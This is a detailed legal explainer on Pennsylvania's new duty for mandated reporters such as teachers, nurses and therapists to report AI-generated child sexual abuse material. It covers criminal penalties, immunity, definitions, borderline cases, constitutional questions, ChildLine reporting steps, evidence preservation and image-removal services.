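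### Penalties for failing to report

Section 6319 of the Child Protective Services Law makes it a crime for a mandated reporter to willfully fail to report. Pennsylvania criminal law generally treats acting knowingly as acting willfully. The offense therefore does not cover a teacher who misses the signs of abuse, but it may cover a principal who recognizes them and does not report in order to protect the school's reputation.

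| Willful failure to report | Grade | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offense | Second-degree misdemeanor | 2 years |
| The abuse is a first-degree felony or worse, and the reporter has direct knowledge of its nature | Third-degree felony | 7 years |
| The silence continues while the reporter knows or has reasonable cause to suspect that the same person is abusing a child, or still has direct contact with children through a job or program | Third-degree felony, or second-degree if the abuse is a first-degree felony or worse | 7 or 10 years |
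| The reporter has an earlier conviction for failing to report | Third-degree felony, or second-degree if the abuse is a first-degree felony or worse | 7 or 10 years |

Prosecutors have at least five years to bring a charge, and longer if the time limit for the crime against the child is longer.

Under this section, a mandated reporter who in good faith reports suspected child abuse to police or the county agency instead of the department has not committed the offense. That exception may prove useful, because legislators have described the new duty in different ways. Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Marcell, Rivera Bill Requiring Immediate Reporting of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) states that schools and other reporters would have to "immediately notify law enforcement". The April text requires them to contact ChildLine, by telephone or electronically. Someone who followed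 the press release and called only the local police would not have complied with section 6311(e), though a prosecutor seems very unlikely to pursue the case.

### Whether the penalties reach a report about material alone

Section 6319 punishes people who fail to report "a case of suspected child abuse". That wording predates any duty to report child sexual abuse material itself, and the April version of House Bill 2474 does not amend it.

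The penalties for failing to report very probably apply when a student commits a listed crime. The list arguably doesn't make the student's act "child abuse", but it does make the act subject to the chapter's reporting requirements, which section 6319 enforces. Lancaster's district attorney, Adams, seems to have read the section that way, since Adams's reason for not charging the school's staff makes sense only if failing to report one of the original six crimes could have been an offense.

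The higher grades of the offense may not apply to these cases. A charge for continuing silence requires ongoing "child abuse" by the same person, or that person's continuing contact with children through a job, program, activity or service. A student who keeps making deepfakes of classmates is not committing child abuse as the chapter defines it, and it is not clear that attending school counts as a "program". A principal who said nothing for six months while a student made hundreds of images might therefore face only the basic misdemeanor.

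The case for penalizing a failure to report is weaker when it rests only on the stand-alone duty. Pennsylvania courts must interpret penal provisions strictly, and section 6311(e) in the April version requires only "a report", without calling it a report of suspected child abuse. Senate Bill 1050, as introduced, required "a report of suspected child abuse", which would have matched section 6319 almost word for word, but House Bill 2474 omits that phrase. A defense lawyer could argue that legislators removed the link to the penalties and that a court should not restore it.

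Prosecutors could reasonably reply that the duty is in a section entitled "Persons required to report suspected child abuse", and that subsection (c) treats both kinds of report alike. Courts also presume that legislators want the whole of a statute to have effect, and a duty has little effect if anyone can ignore it without consequence. Legislators may have omitted the phrase "suspected child abuse" because a student's deepfake may fall outside the definition of child abuse, and the phrase might have given schools a new excuse not to report it.

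This question will not matter in most school cases. If a teacher knows that a student has made a sexual deepfake of a classmate, there is an identifiable victim and probably a listed crime, so a prosecutor would not need the stand-alone duty. The doubt is greatest in the broadest applications of the duty, such as the nurse who hears about an unknown girl at another school. Prosecuting such a case would be possible but risky. Unless the wording of Act 87 removes the doubt, it will remain until legislators amend section 6319 or a court decides such a case.

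Schools also face civil claims that do not depend on section 6319. In a negligence lawsuit like the one in Lancaster, but over events after January 20, 2027, parents could cite the failure to report as evidence that the school was careless.

### Protection for people who report

Section 6318 gives immunity to people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. The immunity also covers schools and people who cooperate with an investigation or testify in a resulting case. If an accused boy's parents sue a teacher for defamation over a mistaken report, the teacher can rely on this immunity. The parents would have to overcome a legal presumption that the teacher, as a mandated reporter, acted in good faith.

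The same phrase causes the same difficulty here, but a court has more room to resolve it in the reporter's favor. The rule of strict interpretation protects people from unexpected punishment, and extending immunity punishes nobody. The presumption of good faith also covers anyone required to report under any part of section 6311, which would include the new subsection (e). It would be strange to presume that a reporter acted in good faith and then deny the immunity that depends on it. A cautious reporter can reduce the remaining risk by telling ChildLine about both the material and any child who may have been harmed.

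Section 6320 also lets employees sue in the county court if their employer fires or otherwise penalizes them for making a good-faith report, and the court may order reinstatement with back pay. This section, too, refers to reports of suspected child abuse. The criminal statute on intimidation and retaliation, section 4958 of Title 18, is more clearly tied to the new duty because the amended section 6311(c) applies it to investigations that begin with a staff member's report of material. An administrator who threatens a teacher to stop such an investigation could therefore face a criminal charge.

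Therapists worry instead about whether they may break a confidence. Section 6311.1 overrides most professional confidentiality when child abuse is involved, although it preserves certain confidential communications with clergy and lawyers. A 15-year-old might tell a psychologist that he has made sexual deepfakes of a classmate. If making them is a listed crime, the chapter's reporting requirements apply, probably including the rule that confidentiality doesn't excuse a failure to report. If only the stand-alone duty applies, the April text has no rule on confidentiality. The psychologist then has an apparently unconditional duty to report and an older duty to keep the patient's secret, with only the wording about "child abuse" to help decide between them.

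## Deciding whether an image must be reported

A teacher who hears about a sexual picture of a student must decide whether the law covers it, usually without having seen it. Both the listed crimes and the stand-alone duty depend on criminal statutes that the Pennsylvania General Assembly rewrote in *Act 125* (2024).

### What the definitions cover

Section 6312(g) of the criminal code defines CSAM as any picture, film, book or other material that shows someone under 18 in a "prohibited sexual act", real or simulated. Artificially generated CSAM must meet two conditions:

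- It "appears to authentically depict" a child under 18 in a prohibited sexual act, or a simulation of one, that did not happen.
- Its production depended substantially on "technical means" such as AI or photo editing software, rather than on another person's ability to impersonate the child.

The first condition probably excludes a crude collage that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The second excludes a film in which an adult actor plays a teenager. The software need not be AI, so a realistic fake made by hand in a photo editor also counts.

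The term "prohibited sexual act" includes nudity if the picture shows it "for the purpose of sexual stimulation or gratification of any person who might view" it. A family photograph of a toddler in the bath and a doctor's photograph of a rash do not meet that test, but most fake nudes of teenagers do. A student might say that he made one to humiliate a classmate and not to arouse anybody, but that is a weak excuse because the test covers "any person who might view" the picture, and a teacher cannot check his claim.

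The intimate-image offense in section 3131 covers an "artificially generated sexual depiction" of anyone, adult or child. A depiction qualifies if it shows nudity, whatever the purpose of the nudity. But a person commits the offense only by spreading the picture with hostile intent, so a boy who makes a fake nude and keeps it to himself has not committed this offense. Section 3131 covers a genuine photograph only if it shows a current or former sexual or intimate partner.

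### Reasonable cause to suspect

The test for "reasonable cause to suspect" is roughly whether the known facts would lead a reasonable person in the reporter's position to suspect that the material exists. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Definitions* for the chapter does not define the phrase. It does define "substantial evidence", which must outweigh any inconsistent evidence. A county agency needs substantial evidence to record a finding of abuse after an investigation, but a reporter does not have to weigh the evidence in this way.

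A student's statement that he saw the picture on a friend's phone meets that test. So does a call from a parent who describes a screenshot, even if the parent never sends it. A rumor is enough if it has details that make it credible, such as the name of the girl, the boy or the app. A remark that "people here are making deepfakes" is too vague because it does not identify any particular material. A teacher who hears it can ask the student what he means, and the answer may well create a duty to report.

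The reporter does not need to see the image, and asking to see it is a bad way to settle a doubt because deliberately viewing CSAM can be a crime. The reporter also does not need to know who made it. VictimLaw's *23 Pa.C.S. § 6311* (2025) sets out the existing rule to that effect for reports of suspected child abuse, but the April version of House Bill 2474 does not repeat it for reports of material. The same should hold for those reports, since a person can suspect that an image exists without knowing who made it.

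The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *SB1050* (2025) would originally have applied the duty to a reporter who "comes into contact with or has reasonable cause to suspect" the material. House Bill 2474 omits the part about contact. A teacher who recognizes CSAM must report it under either wording, but the narrower version better protects a librarian who hands in a lost phone without knowing what is on it.

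The reporter also does not have to work out whether a realistic picture is genuine, because the reporting duty covers both CSAM and artificially generated CSAM. Gabriella Glenning, an assistant district attorney in Montgomery County, said that investigators need "substantial investigative resources" to tell the difference, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania bill seeks to close ‘loophole’ for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials* (2025).

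In WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026), Rivera, the bill's sponsor, said there was "no guesswork" about whether an AI image is real or whether the child meant to do it. That is right, but someone deciding whether to report an image may still have to guess how old the person in it is or whether it is sexual.

### Seven cases

The table applies the April version to seven situations. The last three are the least certain.

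| Situation | Must a mandated reporter report it? | Wording that decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| A fake nude of a classmate | Yes | "Artificially generated child sexual abuse material" |
| A rumor, with no image found | Yes, if the rumor is specific and credible | "Reasonable cause to suspect the existence" |
| A clothed deepfake that mocks a student | No, unless it is sexual | "Prohibited sexual act" |
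| A fake nude of an adult teacher | No | "A child under 18 years of age" |
| A realistic nude of a child who does not exist | Unclear, but probably yes | "Appears to authentically depict a child" |
| A nude that a teenager took and shared willingly | Unclear; yes on a literal reading | "Whether or not the material was created" by a minor |
| An image made in another state | Yes if there is a copy in Pennsylvania; otherwise unclear | No wording limits the duty by place |

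### Fake nudes and rumors

A teacher who learns from a student that a 15-year-old boy has made a fake nude of a classmate must report it under the stand-alone duty.

It is harder to say whether the boy has also committed a listed crime. Under the text in WomensLaw's *Sexual abuse of children*, section 6312 does not apply to conduct that section 6321 prohibits, with some exceptions. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Transmission of sexually explicit images by minor* sets out section 6321, the milder law for minors who hold or send sexual images. Section 6321 covers images of other minors aged 12 or older, and Act 125 extended it to artificially generated ones. Section 3131 also has an exception for matters that section 6321 covers. A school's lawyer could therefore argue that a boy who sends around a fake nude of a 14-year-old has committed only the section 6321 offense, which is not on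 the April version's list.

There are good replies to this argument. Section 6321 has its own exception for matters covered by section 6312, so each section makes an exception for the other. Section 6321 also excludes pictures of sexual intercourse and several other sexual acts, which leaves those under section 6312. The Lancaster prosecutors charged both boys with manufacturing CSAM even though the boys were 14 when they made the images. Legislators also added section 6312 to a list that matters only when a child is responsible, which would achieve little if section 6321 covered most of those cases instead. A teacher doesn't have to settle this question, because the stand-alone duty depends on what the picture shows and not on which offense the boy committed.

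In the second case, two students tell a counselor a rumor that a boy has made nude videos of girls they name. The boy denies it, and nobody finds a video. The counselor must report as soon as the students speak, because their account gives reasonable cause for suspicion, and a later search that finds nothing does not remove that duty. If the students admit inventing the story before the counselor can call, no report is required, because the counselor no longer suspects anything.

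### Clothed deepfakes and adult victims

A student makes and posts a fake video of a classmate dancing in a clown costume to make fun of her. The school may have to deal with it as bullying, but the new duties do not apply because the video shows no nudity or sexual act, so it is neither CSAM nor an intimate image. It might still be a crime under Act 35 of 2025, which, according to the Office of School Climate and Well-Being, prohibits making a forged digital likeness with intent to defraud or injure someone. That offense is not on the April version's list.

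A picture of two clothed students can still be CSAM if it shows them simulating a sexual act. Images of students in swimwear are harder to judge. Section 6321 defines nudity as the showing of certain parts of the body with "less than a fully opaque covering", and if the same meaning applies to section 6312, an ordinary bikini is not nudity. But "prohibited sexual act" also includes "lewd exhibition of the genitals". In *United States v. Knox* (1994), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania held that similar words in a federal statute could apply to girls whose clothes covered their genitals, because the camera lingered on their bodies. State courts do not have to read Pennsylvania's law the same way, so a deepfake of a girl dancing in a bikini, like those the Radnor boy admitted making, is a borderline case. If another student says that the girl is nude in the video, as happened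 at Radnor, that account is enough to require a report.

A fake nude of an adult teacher is not CSAM, because it does not depict a child. A student who spreads it to embarrass the teacher may be committing the section 3131 offense, but the list covers only crimes "against a child", so colleagues have no duty to call ChildLine. The teacher can go to the police. If the picture also shows a student in a sexual scene with the teacher, it depicts a child and colleagues must report it.

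The same rule applies to a student who has turned 18. A fake nude of an 18-year-old generally falls outside both duties, but one made from a photograph taken when she was 16 may well "appear" to show a child. A teacher who does not know the student's age, or which photograph the image was made from, usually has reasonable cause to suspect that it shows a minor.

### A child who does not exist

Some AI images show a realistic child who does not exist. Leslie Slingsby, who runs the children's advocacy center Mission Kids, told legislators that such images might not be reportable under the law at the time. Slingsby explained that the Child Protective Services Law defines a child as an individual under 18, and an invented child is not an individual (Slingsby, 2025, *Testimony on the Harm of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*). Slingsby thought that a sexual image using a real child's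 face "clearly" met the standard for reportable abuse. It did when an adult or another perpetrator made the image, but the child-on-child exclusion usually applied when a classmate made it.

The stand-alone duty does not require a victim, so it avoids most of this problem. It is still unclear whether "a child" in section 6312(g) must be real. The mention of a person who could "physically impersonate the child" seems to refer to a particular child. But the sponsors of Act 125 complained, according to a press release from Senator Baker, that the older statute prohibited only "images of actual children", and they wanted to cover images made entirely by software. The broader reading, which includes invented children, is more likely to be right. In practice, a reporter who sees a realistic picture will rarely know that the child is invented, and so will have reasonable cause to suspect CSAM of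 one kind or the other.

Slingsby also wanted an official finding against people who make synthetic material, to keep them out of jobs with children. The April version does not provide for such a finding. Under that version, the police receive every report and the county agency may receive one, but the definition of child abuse stays the same.

#### The First Amendment

The broader reading raises a constitutional question. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that "appear to be" of a minor. The Court had earlier allowed governments to ban CSAM, even when it was not legally obscene, because making it involves abusing a child. It found that this reason did not apply to computer images made without any real child. The government argued that such images encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people who possess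 real ones. The Court rejected these arguments, mainly because the link to actual abuse was too indirect and because a government may not ban lawful speech to catch unlawful speech. Slingsby repeated much of the government's reasoning to legislators in 2025.

The ruling did not protect obscene images, which governments may generally ban from sale and distribution whether or not they show a real person. It also did not decide whether the First Amendment protects altered pictures of real, identifiable children, though the Court remarked that these affect the interests of actual children. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such pictures. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) and *United States v. Mecham* (2020), defendants had put children's faces on adults' bodies, and the courts held that the First Amendment did not protect the results. In *United States v. Anderson*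 (2014), another appeals court thought that a similar picture was not automatically outside the First Amendment, but found the government's interest in protecting the child strong enough to justify the conviction. Those cases involved older editing methods, but their reasoning fits a deepfake of a classmate, because it also shows a real, recognizable child.

Prosecutors have a weaker case when an AI image shows an invented child. In *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in February 2025 that the government could not punish a man for possessing, in his own home, obscene AI-made images of children. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material, but allowed charges of producing and distributing the images to proceed. The government appealed. Pennsylvania's definition of artificially generated CSAM does not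 require the image to be obscene, and its phrase "appears to authentically depict a child" is close to the wording that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. A conviction for possessing a picture of an invented child could therefore be overturned on appeal.

A duty to report is easier to defend than a conviction because reporting a picture does not punish anyone for it. Police can find out whether the child is real, but a teacher cannot, and a judge must find probable cause that a crime has occurred before approving a search warrant. If mandated reporters could ignore every picture that might be synthetic, they would also fail to report pictures of real children.

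The reporting duty has its own constitutional problems, which concern privacy more than speech. California requires therapists to report patients who admit to viewing CSAM online. In *Mathews v. Becerra* (2019), the California Supreme Court let therapists proceed with a lawsuit arguing that this requirement violates patients' privacy. The court relied on California's constitution, so the decision does not bind Pennsylvania. But a Pennsylvania psychologist whose patient admits to looking at synthetic images could raise a similar objection, which would be strongest if the patient had a constitutional right to possess the images.

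### Pictures teenagers take of themselves

A 16-year-old girl takes a nude picture of herself and sends it to her boyfriend, who is also 16. He doesn't show it to anyone. She mentions the picture to the school nurse while asking about something else.

Pennsylvania's criminal law is lenient when a minor sends a nude selfie to a boyfriend. Section 6312 does not apply to a minor who takes or keeps a nude picture of only himself or herself. Sending the picture is a summary offense, the lowest grade of crime, under section 6321, and so is the boyfriend's keeping it. A judge must first consider referring either of them to a diversionary program, and expunges the charge if they complete it. Neither has committed a crime on the April version's list, because section 3131 requires an intent to harass, annoy or alarm.

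On a literal reading, the stand-alone duty requires the nurse to call ChildLine even though a minor made the picture, and the department must send the report to the police. The picture shows a child under 18, nude, for the purpose of arousing a viewer, and the definition of CSAM has no exception for consent. The lenient rules are in other parts of the criminal code, and section 6311(e) refers only to the definitions. The sponsors' description in the Times Leader supports this reading. They said that mandated reporters would have to report "all instances" of CSAM they become aware of, including material made by a minor.

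One argument against this reading is that the exceptions in section 6312 begin "This section does not apply", and that section includes the definitions. If the section does not apply to a girl who photographs herself, perhaps the picture is not CSAM for reporting purposes. But the exception is for the "individual", not the picture, and it does not cover the boyfriend.

The stronger objection is that legislators probably did not mean to send every private picture back to the police. They created section 6321 in 2012 to help police deal with sexting by juveniles, according to the Juvenile Court Judges' Commission's *Considerations in Response to Pennsylvania's Sexting Statute*. Under the older law, teenagers risked the same felony charges as adults who exploit children. In 2008, officials at a Wyoming County school district gave prosecutors students' phones containing pictures of nude and partly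 dressed girls. The district attorney threatened to charge girls who appeared in the pictures unless they attended an education program. In *Miller v. Mitchell* (2010), a federal appeals court blocked a prosecution of one of them. The legislature softened the law after such cases, and nothing in the sponsors' accounts of the Lancaster and Bucks County scandals suggests that it wanted all private pictures reported.

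One part of the Child Protective Services Law's definition of sexual abuse excludes consensual activity between people who are 14 or older and within four years of each other in age. The April version does not extend that exclusion to the stand-alone duty. This may have been an oversight, but courts do not usually add exceptions that legislators left out.

The literal reading is therefore safer for the nurse but may be worse for students. A girl who knows that the nurse must report her picture has a reason not to mention it, even if her boyfriend later threatens to send it to others. The nurse can't help her unless she comes forward. If the final wording of Act 87 matches the April version, the legislature could fix this with a short exception for pictures that a teenager took alone and shared willingly, as long as nobody has threatened the teenager or passed the picture on.

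### Images made in another state

A wrestler in Erie tells his coach that his cousin in Ohio made a fake nude of a girl at the cousin's school. If the cousin sent the wrestler a copy, the coach must report it because the material is in Pennsylvania. The same is true if someone in Ohio makes a fake nude of an Erie student and it reaches her classmates. The location of the app's servers does not matter, and the coach could rarely find it out.

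The case is less clear if the picture never left Ohio and everyone involved lives there. The stand-alone duty depends on the "existence" of material and has no geographic limit, so a literal reading requires a report. However, one could argue that a Pennsylvania child protection law is meant for events with some connection to the state. The listed crimes probably do not provide another basis for requiring a report, since the state's criminal code generally applies only when part of an offense occurs in Pennsylvania. But the April version tells the department to send each report to "the appropriate law enforcement agency", which could include the police in Ohio. The coach also cannot be sure that the wrestler has no copy, which is probably reason enough to call.

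## Making a report and what the authorities do with it

A mandated reporter who suspects that a reportable image exists should contact ChildLine before telling the principal and before anyone at the school investigates. Most of the procedure is in section 6313 of the Child Protective Services Law, which is older than House Bill 2474.

### Contacting ChildLine

The reporter must immediately call ChildLine or file a report online. The number is 1-800-932-0313 and the website is the Child Welfare Portal, according to ATrain Education's *Pennsylvania*, a course for mandated reporters.

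Anyone who reports by phone must also send a written report on form CY-47 within 48 hours, to the department or the county agency assigned to the case. If the reporter never sends the form, the county agency must proceed as though it had arrived. An online report needs no written follow-up once the department confirms receipt, and the confirmation is useful evidence if parents later doubt that the school acted, as some did at Radnor. A phone call may suit an urgent case better because the caseworker can ask questions.

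The 48-hour rule may not apply to every report about an image. In the April version, the wording of the stand-alone duty refers to the telephone line and the online system but not to a written follow-up. School staff must follow up in writing because section 6311(c) requires them to report "in accordance with section 6313". A foster parent who telephones about an image may not have to, and can avoid the question by filing online.

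Section 6313 lists what a written report must include "if known":

- the names and addresses of the child and parents;
- the age and sex of the people involved, and who is in the family;
- what happened, where, and any earlier abuse;
- who was responsible and how that person is related to the child;
- where the information came from, how to contact the reporter, and what the reporter has already done.

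The words "if known" mean a teacher should not delay a report to find a missing address. The list predates deepfakes and leaves out some facts that police most need. The Office of School Climate and Well-Being asks families who send in a tip for the app, the account, the person involved, and when and where the image appeared. A teacher can give ChildLine the same details.

Section 6313 also addresses part of therapists' confidentiality problem. A mandated reporter may release the information necessary to report suspected child abuse, or to report a crime against a child to police, without violating the Mental Health Procedures Act, a state law that protects treatment records. A report to ChildLine about an image alone may not fit either description. A psychologist is more clearly protected if the report describes a crime against an identifiable child and also goes to the police.

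### Why telling the principal is not enough

School staff must tell the principal immediately after they report. Those who learned the rules long ago may remember the opposite order, because until the end of 2014 staff had to notify the person in charge, who then had to make the report. Legislators changed this after the Jerry Sandusky scandal at Pennsylvania State University, where an assistant coach told his superiors about abuse he had seen and they did not report it to the authorities. They gave the duty to report to the person who suspects abuse and deleted the phrase "assume the responsibility and" from the sentence about the person in charge. A teacher who tells only the principal has therefore not reported, even if the principal promises to take care of it.

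The rule that an institution need make only one report can mislead staff. It excuses other teachers from calling about the same picture only if someone has already called. A teacher who hears that "the office is handling it" should ask who contacted ChildLine and when. If nobody can answer, the teacher should report.

The chapter also does not define when two reports concern the same matter. Suppose a school reports a fake nude of one girl on Monday, and on Thursday a counselor learns of pictures of two other girls. Monday's report probably does not cover them, and the police need to know about them either way. The rule also applies separately to each institution, so a pediatrician who hears about the picture from the girl must report it even if her school already has. Extra reports take up ChildLine's time, but reporters risk little because the chapter gives immunity for good-faith reports.

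### When to call the police as well

The April version does not require a mandated reporter to call the police. It is still sensible to do so when a few hours could matter, for instance because:

- a child is in immediate danger or may harm themselves;
- someone is threatening to spread a picture unless the child sends money or more images, which is known as sextortion;
- the picture is still spreading;
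- the person who made it knows that adults have found out and may delete it.

The first case warrants a 911 call. In the others, calling the local police department's ordinary number is usually enough. Representative Marcell, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the Pennsylvania House Republicans press release that the internal review the Bucks County school conducted before calling police "had consequences for both the investigation and victims."

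A reporter who calls the police must still report to ChildLine, although someone who mistakenly calls only the police, in good faith, has not committed the offense of failing to report. Police must ordinarily pass such a report on and send the department details within 48 hours, according to VictimLaw's *23 Pa.C.S. § 6334* (2025). They are exempt when the suspect is a typical classmate, so the state might have no record of the case.

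A tip to Safe2Say Something does not replace the report either, because a different state agency runs that line.

Parents are not mandated reporters, so they follow a different order. The Office of School Climate and Well-Being advises families to contact the police or Safe2Say first, then the school so it can support the student. Parents may also call ChildLine.

### Keeping evidence without copying images

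School staff should not copy, forward or go looking for the images. A screenshot of a fake nude is another copy of it, and intentionally possessing CSAM is a crime. Section 6312 of the criminal code has an exception for a genuine educational, governmental or judicial purpose, but a principal would be unwise to rely on it to collect copies. Section 6314 of the Child Protective Services Law lets mandated reporters photograph a child who is the subject of a report, but it appears alongside rules on X-rays and medical tests and is evidently meant for documenting injuries, not for copying images from a screen.

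Staff can write down what a student tells them, including account names, the name of a group chat, and who has seen the picture. These notes may be more useful to police than a screenshot, because police can use them to work out which companies to subpoena, as they did with Snapchat at Council Rock. The school should also keep its own records, such as emails, tips and dated notes of who told whom.

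Phones are more difficult. Police generally need a warrant to search one, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014). A principal who scrolls through a boy's photographs may view illegal material, change what is on the phone and give the boy's lawyer grounds to challenge the evidence. The principal could take the phone under the school's ordinary rules and give it to an officer without looking through it. However, the boy would then know he is under suspicion, and he may be able to delete online copies from another device. If the police can answer quickly, it is better to ask them before taking the phone.

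Students and parents who were sent the picture on their phones may, like one Radnor mother, not know whether to save or delete it. The Office of School Climate and Well-Being tells families not to forward, download or repost images, but doesn't say what to do with a copy they already have.

Someone in that position should leave the phone alone, call the police promptly and ask what to do. Deleting the picture may destroy evidence, while keeping it indefinitely may be a crime. Federal law gives a defense to a person who has fewer than three such images and promptly either destroys them or reports them to police and gives police access, as long as nobody else sees them in the meantime. That defense does not bind Pennsylvania prosecutors, but they have little reason to charge a girl who brings them a picture of herself.

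### Getting images removed

The state also advises families to report the image to the platform as soon as possible so that it can be removed. It recommends choosing the most serious category that is accurate, such as sexual content involving a minor.

Families can also use Take It Down, a free service from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It turns an image into a "hash", a string of characters that identifies it, without uploading the image. Participating platforms compare the hash with what their users post and remove matches. The service works for AI-generated pictures as well as real ones, and a child can use it before anyone has posted the picture.

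The service needs the file to make the hash, so a girl who has only heard about a fake nude has nothing to submit. She should not ask a friend to send it to her, but she or her parents can still report the account or post that contains it. The service also cannot get a picture removed from platforms that do not participate or from a classmate's phone.

A federal law with the same name, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires platforms that mainly host material from their users to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request if the person shown did not consent to its publication. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Both requirements took effect on May 19, 2026, and cover realistic AI-generated images. A parent can make the request for a child. The request must be signed, give contact details, identify the image well enough for the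 platform to find it, and state that the person shown did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules. They do not apply to email, and they may be of little use for pictures that students share in private messages, because the Act concerns images "published" on the platform.

Removing a post does not necessarily destroy the evidence, because the company may still have its own records. Under federal law, a company that reports apparent CSAM to the National Center must keep the material for a year. Police can also require a company to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other order. Parents who have noted the account and the location of the post, and have told the police, do not need to leave the picture online for weeks. They should ask the investigator whether to wait a few hours before having it removed, so that the preservation request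 goes out first.

### How reports reach the police and the county agency

Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's April version, the department must send a copy of each report about CSAM to the appropriate law enforcement agency. It can choose whether to also send a copy to the appropriate county child welfare agency.

That version sets no deadline for sending the copy to the police. Supporters have described a faster process. House Republicans promised immediate notice, and a release from Pennsylvania House Democrats described reporters as telling law enforcement "quickly". The staff analysis for the Pennsylvania House Judiciary Committee comes closest to describing the actual route, and its opening summary states that the department must "immediately transmit" reports to police. But the word "immediately" is absent from both the bill and the analysis's detailed description of it, and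 the analysis carries a notice that it does not represent the House's legislative intent.

The omission stands out because the same chapter requires faster action on ordinary abuse reports. Section 6334(b), on referrals to county agencies, requires the department to "immediately transmit" a notice, according to Counsel Stack, a legal research service. A court could infer from this difference that legislators did not intend to require immediate forwarding here. It could also conclude that a report which mandated reporters must make immediately should be forwarded without delay. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the April text leaves unclear whether forwarding a report the next morning is late.

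Senators may have added a deadline when they amended the bill in October, but the Altoona Mirror's account of the signed law mentions no time limit. If Act 87 has none, the department could set one, since section 6306 requires it to issue the regulations needed to carry out the chapter.

"Appropriate" also needs a definition. The boy and the girl may live in different towns and the school may be in a third, each with its own police department. A reporter can help by giving ChildLine all three locations and the name of any officer who already knows about the case.

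A report that mentions a listed crime or an identifiable victim should also count as an ordinary report under the older rules. If a teacher tells ChildLine only that "there is a picture going around," the county agency has little reason to act, but it has reason to ask whether the girl in it needs help if the teacher adds that she has stopped coming to school.

### What the authorities can do when a child made the image

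#### Police

In most cases between classmates, the police investigate alone. They can interview students, ask a judge for warrants, and seek records from the companies whose apps the students used. They can also decide that there is too little evidence to continue. A report under House Bill 2474 does not require them to bring a charge or use any particular method.

The county agency joins the police investigation if the boy is the girl's stepbrother and lives with her (VictimLaw, *23 Pa.C.S. § 6334.1*, 2025).

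#### Juvenile probation

Under the April version, ChildLine does not send its reports to juvenile probation officers. These officers usually become involved when police refer a child to juvenile court. Their powers are in the state's juvenile court law, which Justia's *Juvenile Matters* (2025) lists as another Chapter 63, in Title 42.

A probation officer reviews the allegation and can sometimes settle it without a formal case. In an "informal adjustment", the child and parents agree to conditions such as counseling, usually for up to six months. This may suit a boy who made one picture, admits it and has shown it to nobody. In a more serious case, a judge decides whether the child committed the offense and needs treatment, supervision or rehabilitation. The judge can then order restitution, placement outside the home or probation, which the Lancaster boys received.

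The juvenile court cannot treat a child under 10 as delinquent, so if a nine-year-old uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image, the case is more likely to go to the county agency.

#### The county agency

The county agency usually cannot record a finding of child abuse against a classmate, but it can assess whether either child needs "general protective services". The chapter uses this term for help to children whose safety or development is at risk for reasons other than abuse. Section 6375, as published by Counsel Stack, requires every county agency to offer a program of these services.

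The boy may need them as much as the girl. A caseworker might learn that an adult online encouraged him to make the pictures, or that he has been a victim himself. If an adult was involved, the case may also become an ordinary child abuse investigation.

Before offering a family services after an investigation, the agency must explain that it has no legal authority to make them accept, though it may add that it can start court proceedings, according to Justia's *Voluntary or court-ordered services; findings of child abuse* (2023). Rehabilitative services, such as counseling, are also either voluntary or court-ordered, as Counsel Stack's *Rehabilitative services for child and family* shows. A judge would want evidence that a child lacks proper care, and one deepfake is unlikely to be enough.

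#### Children's advocacy centers

A girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her may have to describe it to a teacher, a principal, an officer and a caseworker. Children's advocacy centers exist partly to reduce this repetition. They bring police, prosecutors, child welfare workers, medical staff and therapists into one place, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Crime and Delinquency's *Governor Shapiro Signs Act 84, Establishing Child Victim Recovery Fund*. The center in northeastern Pennsylvania offers forensic interviews, in which a trained interviewer questions a child so that investigators can use the answers. It expects to serve more than 700 children in 2026.

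House Bill 2474 does not guarantee anyone an appointment at a center, but the possibility of a forensic interview is a good reason for a school to ask only what it needs to make the report and keep students safe. Repeated questioning can distress a child and create small differences between accounts that a defense lawyer will later point out.

### Schools' duties under the July 2026 law

A separate law on school governance, which Shapiro signed in July 2026, gives schools more to do. According to WDAC, a radio station in Lancaster County, schools must:

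- have a procedure for investigating every allegation of bullying or cyberbullying;
- notify the parents of every student involved immediately after confirming an incident;
- report digital offenses and forgery that involve AI to the state Department of Education.

The law also adds suicide prevention and cyberbullying to employee training.

A teacher must report an image to ChildLine on reasonable suspicion, but the school doesn't have to tell parents until it has confirmed the bullying. A principal who confuses the two duties might finish an investigation before calling anyone. The school should report first, and it can tell a girl's parents about a serious allegation before confirming the details.

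Telling the boy's parents early is riskier, because he or they may delete what is on his phone before the police secure it. The parents are entitled to know about a confirmed incident, but the school will usually suspect one some time before it has confirmation, so it can involve the police first and still notify both families on time.

Some deepfakes may fall outside the parental notice rule. The state's school code has defined bullying as conduct in a "school setting", which means school property, a school bus, a bus stop or a school activity. Council Rock and Radnor both described their cases as mainly off campus. Unless the July law changed that definition, a district could argue that a picture made and shared at home is not bullying under the code, though it may affect the girl at school just as badly. It would still be sensible for the district to tell her parents.

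The report to the Department of Education does not replace the one to ChildLine. WDAC gives no deadline for the education report and does not define the offenses that report covers. The word "forgery" suggests that they include the forged digital likeness offense in Act 35 of 2025. If so, a malicious clothed deepfake of a student might have to be reported to the Department of Education even though nobody has to report it to ChildLine.

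### An example, hour by hour

Suppose that on Thursday, February 4, 2027, a 15-year-old boy posts a fake nude of a ninth-grade girl on social media. The times below are invented and assume that Act 87 follows the April version.

| Time | What happens | How delay can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:10 a.m. | A student tells an art teacher about the picture. The teacher does not look at it, but writes down both students' names and the account name. | The teacher asks for proof or waits until classes end. |
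| 10:20 a.m. | The teacher telephones ChildLine. | The teacher goes to the principal first, or cannot get through and does not file online. |
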